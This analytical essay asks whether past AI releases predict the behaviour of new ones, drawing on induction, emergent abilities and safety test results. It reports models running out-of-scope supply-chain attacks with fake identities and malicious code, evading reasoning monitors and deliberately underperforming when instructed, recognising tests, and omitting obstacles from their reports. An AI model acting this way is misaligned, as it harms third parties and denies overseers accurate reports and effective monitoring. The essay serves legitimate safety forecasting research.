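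Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that some of the most important failures won't appear until a system is powerful enough to be dangerous, and that there will be no second try after that. The UK's AI Security Institute makes a milder claim, reported in Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). It says that fully assessing a model requires spotting failures that no earlier model has shown, and that nobody yet knows how to do this.

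### Russell's chicken

Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912) describes a man who feeds a chicken every day of its life and then wrings its neck. Russell concludes that the chicken would have benefited from a more refined view of how regular the world is.

Suppose the farmer kills every chicken on its hundredth day. After 99 safe days, the rule for short records gives a 1 in 101 chance of death on the next day, when death is certain. A constant forecast of 1% would have been perfectly calibrated over the chicken's life, with a Brier score of 0.0099, but it would not have distinguished the day of death from the 99 safe days.

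The farm's records of other chickens, all of which died on day 100, would have given a much better forecast. So would knowing why the farmer was feeding the chicken. Each meal brought it closer to a weight at which it was worth killing, so its days were never exchangeable. The example shows that a count can fail badly when the risk depends on something that grows unnoticed. Past cases can still be useful, since anyone who used the farm's records would have been right.

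The argument that each release is new needs a specific reason to think that something relevant has changed. A general doubt that any past record will continue to hold is not enough, because it applies equally to every forecast, including a forecast that the next model will be dangerous. This doubt is David Hume's problem of induction, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* reviews two and a half centuries of replies to it.

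A developer knows more than the chicken did, since it chose how to train the model and can test it before release. But the chicken was better placed in one respect, because other chickens had already reached day 100, while no developer has released a model much more capable than today's.

### What changes between releases

Changes in training method have produced some of the largest surprises. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, and that o1 solved 74%. The scores of earlier chat models gave little reason to expect such a large gain. New training can also introduce faults, such as the calculator hacking that first appeared in GPT-5.1.

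Scale has produced surprises too. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) reported that the largest version of GPT-3 solved 80% of three-digit additions, while a version about one-thirteenth the size solved less than 10%. Equally clean examples are hard to find among recent models, because developers change the size and the training together and seldom publish the details of either.

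A new affordance can make a failure possible for the first time. AISI gave AI agents a hacking challenge with live internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. OpenAI says the instructions named the networks the agents could attack but didn't spell out how they could use the open internet. AISI found that an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. None of them could have happened in a test without an internet connection, so a clean record from such tests would have been no evidence about what the agents would do online.

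The evidence that users adapt is weaker. OpenAI measured how often its models reason about being graded or monitored while they work on replayed coding tasks from its own staff. The rate was higher in the newer tasks than when OpenAI prepared GPT-5.6, which the company takes as a sign that the conversations had changed, but the tasks cover only one company's staff over a few months. In the replay of GPT-5.4's conversations, changes in what people asked accounted for much less of the forecasting error than faults in the simulation did.

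### When the new model is harder to measure

A release can also change how well anyone can observe the model. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. In one test, telling Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning could make it write much less, which occasionally let it escape detection. When instructed to, it could also deliberately underperform on tests without being caught. It can do more without writing any reasoning. OpenAI has found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside unrelated text, so its evasion may be limited to simpler tasks.

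Astra's control over its own reasoning grew during reinforcement learning, a change OpenAI had not planned and had not seen in earlier models. The company is fairly confident that it didn't cause this by directly grading the reasoning, and is still looking for the explanation.

This matters for the replay of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, in which Astra received 34 serious flags and Sol received 73 over 54,218 tasks. That gap is too large to be chance if the tasks are independent. But the graders judged misbehaviour from the models' reasoning. If they caught 80% of Sol's serious cases and only 37% of Astra's, the two models would have seriously misbehaved about equally often. OpenAI has not reported a fall in detection that large for ordinary use, and its evidence of evasion comes mostly from tests in which it told the model to evade. Still, a forecaster can't assume that the fall from 73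 to 34 reflects only a change in misbehaviour.

Astra's reasoning also showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model had voiced such a suspicion, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags, so voiced suspicion doesn't explain the improvement, though unvoiced suspicion might. Apollo Research, a firm that tests models for deception, found even higher rates of suspicion in its own tests and concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour there were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment.

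### Attacks that nobody asked for

AISI's pre-release test of Astra is the most difficult case for anyone who relies on a predecessor's record. AISI gave the model a hard hacking challenge in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Everything was simulated, with other language models supplying the results of Astra's actions, and the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks were off.

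Astra sometimes attacked open-source software unrelated to the challenge. It created fake identities to deceive developers, used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews, and inserted malicious code. Astra carried such an attack through to the end in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. A forecaster who assumed Astra would match Sol's rate would have been too low by a factor of 4.6. One who expected another rise of 6.3 points would have predicted 12.6%, less than half the actual rate.

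Astra may have been less than 4.6 times as willing to attack, despite its higher rate, because completing an attack takes skill as well as willingness. Suppose, using invented figures, that both models had tried in 35% of runs. Success rates of 83% for Astra and 18% for the other model would then have produced the observed results. But AISI found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned activity more often in general, so skill is probably not the whole explanation.

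Astra also often asked for permission before attacking, which neither of the earlier models ever did, and a single rate does not show this change. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

The wording of the task mattered more than the change of model. In the results that AISI supplied for OpenAI's system card, Astra showed this behaviour in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly. The 12% rate is well below the 29.2% that AISI published later, presumably because the test had changed in between. A forecast for "unsanctioned attacks" that leaves out the instructions could be wrong by more than the difference between Sol and Astra.

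It is also unclear whether Astra would do the same outside a simulation. It often considered that its surroundings might not be real, and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that nothing was real, the test would be much weaker evidence about real systems. But in earlier incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before overstepping their limits.

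Most of the other comparisons between the two models went the opposite way:

| Behaviour in a test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Completed an out-of-scope supply-chain attack | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| Attacked a planted server when a hacking task was too hard | 55.4% | 0% |
| Worked around a warning or an access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Followed improper instructions on a message board | 52% | 0% |
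| Falsified data in a research task (Apollo Research) | 36% | 0.17% |
| Serious flag in replayed coding tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% |

The previous-rate baseline failed in every row, usually because it was too pessimistic. Its largest measurable error was on Apollo's test, where Sol's rate was more than 200 times Astra's. But many of these tests target known weaknesses, so they probably exaggerate how much ordinary behaviour changes.

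A LessWrong post, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, argues that the pattern fits "whack-a-mole" training, in which a developer removes the failures it knows about but leaves their cause in place. The post correctly notes that Astra's advantage was much smaller in realistic work environments than on the planted servers, but the twofold to threefold gap it mentions applies when the models have a policy telling them when to ask for confirmation. Without the policy, the rates were 18.8% for Sol and 3.4% for Astra. The post also describes minor flags as almost equally common for the two models, but OpenAI's figures are 19.5% of tasks for Sol and 13.6% for Astra. OpenAI can't have trained Astra on the test on warnings, because it built that test after training had finished. The whack-a-mole explanation could still be right, since it predicts neighbouring failures like the supply-chain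 attacks.

Past incidents still helped the testers decide what to look for. AISI built its test because models had recently attacked real open-source projects, and it calls information from earlier incidents a valuable tool for assessing models. But the testers had to run the new model to learn how often it would behave this way.

### Changes that make little difference

The premise that each release changes something important is easier to defend for training than for results. OpenAI changed parts of Astra's training, from the initial data to the grading during reinforcement learning, yet the model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index was almost exactly on trend. Sol and Astra both scored 95.5 on HealthBench Consensus, a test of health advice, though scores that high leave little room to improve. When a GPT-5 model's rate of some type of misbehaviour stayed close to its predecessor's,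 the old rate usually predicted the new one better than a simulation with the new model did.

Different developers' models can also fail in similar ways. In July 2026 AISI reported that every model it had tested sometimes tried to cheat on its hacking evaluations. AISI defines cheating as taking a prohibited or out-of-scope action to reach the goal. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports rates of 12.6% of runs for GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. Two companies trained these models separately, and the rates differ by a factor of only 1.6.

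Anyone who argues that a release is new needs to specify which outcomes the change affects and why. Averages over many tasks seem to stay fairly predictable when methods change, because a gain on one task can offset a loss on another. This offsetting can't happen when the outcome is the rate of a single behaviour in a single setting.

### Small updates and large ones

Many releases are modest revisions, so the argument seems not to apply to them. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, looks like an example. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports gains over GPT-6 Astra of 5.2 points on a test of professional work and 9 points on a test of scientific work, at less than a third of the cost. The system card, which thezvi quotes at length in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes the new model as similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests.

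But the new model was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports, showed more signs of recognising tests, and was better at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests. OpenAI also had to adjust how readily the model refuses high-risk requests, because its safeguards had become easier to get around with prompts. thezvi argues that similar alignment scores are a bad sign, because as models improve, tests become more misleading and keeping the models safe gets harder.

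A small change in version number gives even less assurance that a model will behave like its predecessor. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it wasn't good enough at staying within its authorised scope or at telling users what it had done. GPT-6 Astra had come out less than a month earlier, with a system card that described better behaviour in these same areas. Because OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra, a record of releases alone omits it. When a developer cancels its worst updates, the released ones make minor updates look more predictable than they are.

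Knowing what changed in a release helps a forecaster more than knowing its version number. The update that made GPT-4o flatter its users was small, but it included a new training reward based on users' approval, which gave anyone who knew about it a reason to check for flattery.

### Counting the surprises

A forecaster can estimate how often some change will matter, even if nobody can tell which one. Across the three GPT-5 launches in OpenAI's study, 13 of 27 rates of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. For a similar launch, she can expect about half of such rates to change that much, and widen her intervals accordingly. One of the three launches brought a significant new kind of misbehaviour, calculator hacking, so the rule for short records gives a probability of (1 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 40%, that the next launch will also bring a new kind.

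AISI's surprise was not unprecedented in size either. When GPT-5.4 launched, the previous-rate baseline was off by a factor of about 5 on the worst of 20 behaviours, slightly more than the factor of 4.6 for Astra's attacks. Those attacks also count as cheating under AISI's own definition. Anyone who had read AISI's July findings could have forecast with confidence that Astra would sometimes cheat in a hacking test, but with much less confidence how often or in what way.

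This reply defends forecasts about a set of behaviours, but not about any single behaviour. Knowing that about half of all rates will change does little to help a manager decide whether to give the new model internet access. The count also gives every surprise equal weight, even though calculator hacking wasted some computation and misled some users, while malicious code in a widely used software package could reach thousands of companies.

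Simulations with the new GPT-5 models predicted the direction of most large changes in disallowed content, which is some evidence against the premise that nobody could tell what would change. But the predictions came from running the new models, which supports the sceptic's view that the old record was not enough.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

For several years, people argued about whether abilities appear in language models without warning. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. The paper listed dozens of cases in which scores stayed near chance as models grew and then rose steeply, so nobody could have forecast the rise by extrapolating from smaller models' scores.

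Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps come largely from the way researchers score the tests. Take GPT-3's three-digit additions. If a model gets each digit right with probability *p*, and the answer has three digits, then

P(whole answer correct) = p³

Suppose a three-digit answer counts only if every digit is right, and errors on the digits are independent. Raising a model's accuracy on each digit from 46% to 93% then raises its score from 10% to 80%. The jump is steeper for longer answers, even though accuracy on each digit may have improved smoothly. Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92% of the apparent sudden jumps in one large collection of tests appeared under one of two all-or-nothing measures. When they rescored some tasks with measures that give partial credit, the improvement was gradual.

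Later work supported parts of both positions. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models by their loss instead of their size. On some tasks, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell below a certain level, even when the scoring gave partial credit. But Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) showed in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that the point where scores start to rise can sometimes be forecast. They trained weak models on a task with varying amounts of data, which makes the rise appear in weaker models, and used the results to estimate where it would appear without that training. In some cases they could predict the rise for models that used up to four times as much computation.

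So a sudden jump in a score is weak evidence of a sudden change in the model, and researchers can sometimes predict the jump. This is less reassuring when people care about the all-or-nothing result itself. AISI's Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong defences, and a model succeeds only if it obtains a particular administrator's password data. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed. If such an attack took ten steps and a model had one chance at each, raising the success rate per step from 60% to 99% would raise the overall success rate from 0.6% to 90%.

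AISI had spent five months building the network and, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in. AISI's forecasters are among the best informed, and GPT-6 Astra's general capability score had not been surprising. The test itself may explain part of the error, because a router fault let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines, and the network had no human defenders. But AISI also saw the models form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools in ways it had not seen in earlier tests. A record of partial progress, such as how many of the necessary steps each model could do separately, would have been a better basis for a forecast than a list of failures.

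### The first dangerous system

Yudkowsky also objects that developers can't learn from a failure that kills everyone. He adds that the methods that kept weaker systems safe may fail on a system that could succeed in acting against people, because some problems arise only in such a system.

The next release will either stay below the dangerous level or pass it, and every earlier release stayed below. Suppose, for illustration, that the next model has a 5% chance of passing it, and that there is a 20% chance of disaster if it does. The risk of disaster is then 1%. Twenty earlier launches without a disaster would barely change either number, because none of them tested a system above that level. The chicken's record has the same defect and is also biased by survival, since any chicken able to look back on its record must have survived so far.

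The argument depends mainly on whether weaker failures that people can detect come before the worst ones. AISI's figures are some evidence that they do, since the rate of attacks rose from zero in GPT-5.5 to 6.3% and then 29.2%, all in a simulation where they did no harm. OpenAI's monitors have also never flagged a harmful action by Astra as part of a broader plan against its developer's wishes.

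The decline in monitorability weakens the case for relying on past releases. A model that intended to misbehave only when it could succeed would have reason to behave well in tests, so its good record would be a result of that intention. There is no evidence that any released model is like this. But the tests that might show it work less well on a model that recognises them, and a LessWrong commentary on the system card, *GPT-6 Astra*, rejects any general conclusion about alignment based on counts from everyday tasks. Yudkowsky's argument establishes that a clean record from weaker models can't justify confidence about such a system, though it doesn't establish how likely one is.

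### A version that could be wrong

"Each release is new" is too vague to refute, because something always changes and a critic can pick out the relevant change afterwards. A narrower claim survives the replies:

*When a release has an affordance or a training method that none of the developer's earlier releases had, the last model's rates will be wrong by a factor of three or more for at least twice as many behaviours as at other releases, and nobody working from the record alone will be able to name those behaviours beforehand.*

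As a rough baseline, at least three of 20 behaviour rates changed by a factor of three or more at the launch of GPT-5.4, which belonged to an established series. If that is typical, the claim predicts six or more such changes at a launch with a new affordance or training method. To test this, someone independent of the developer would have to decide before each launch whether it has either, and the developer would have to measure the same 20 behaviours in the same way in the new model and its predecessor. If launches with a new affordance or training method show no more of these large changes than the others over several years, the first half of the claim is false.

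For the second half, forecasters who have seen only the record would name the five behaviours they expect to change most at each launch. Random guesses would get an average of five right over four launches. Getting ten or more right would be very unlikely by luck and would show that the record helps predict which behaviours will change most. The graders would have to judge the models' actions rather than their written reasoning, because otherwise a model that had only become harder to monitor could appear safer.
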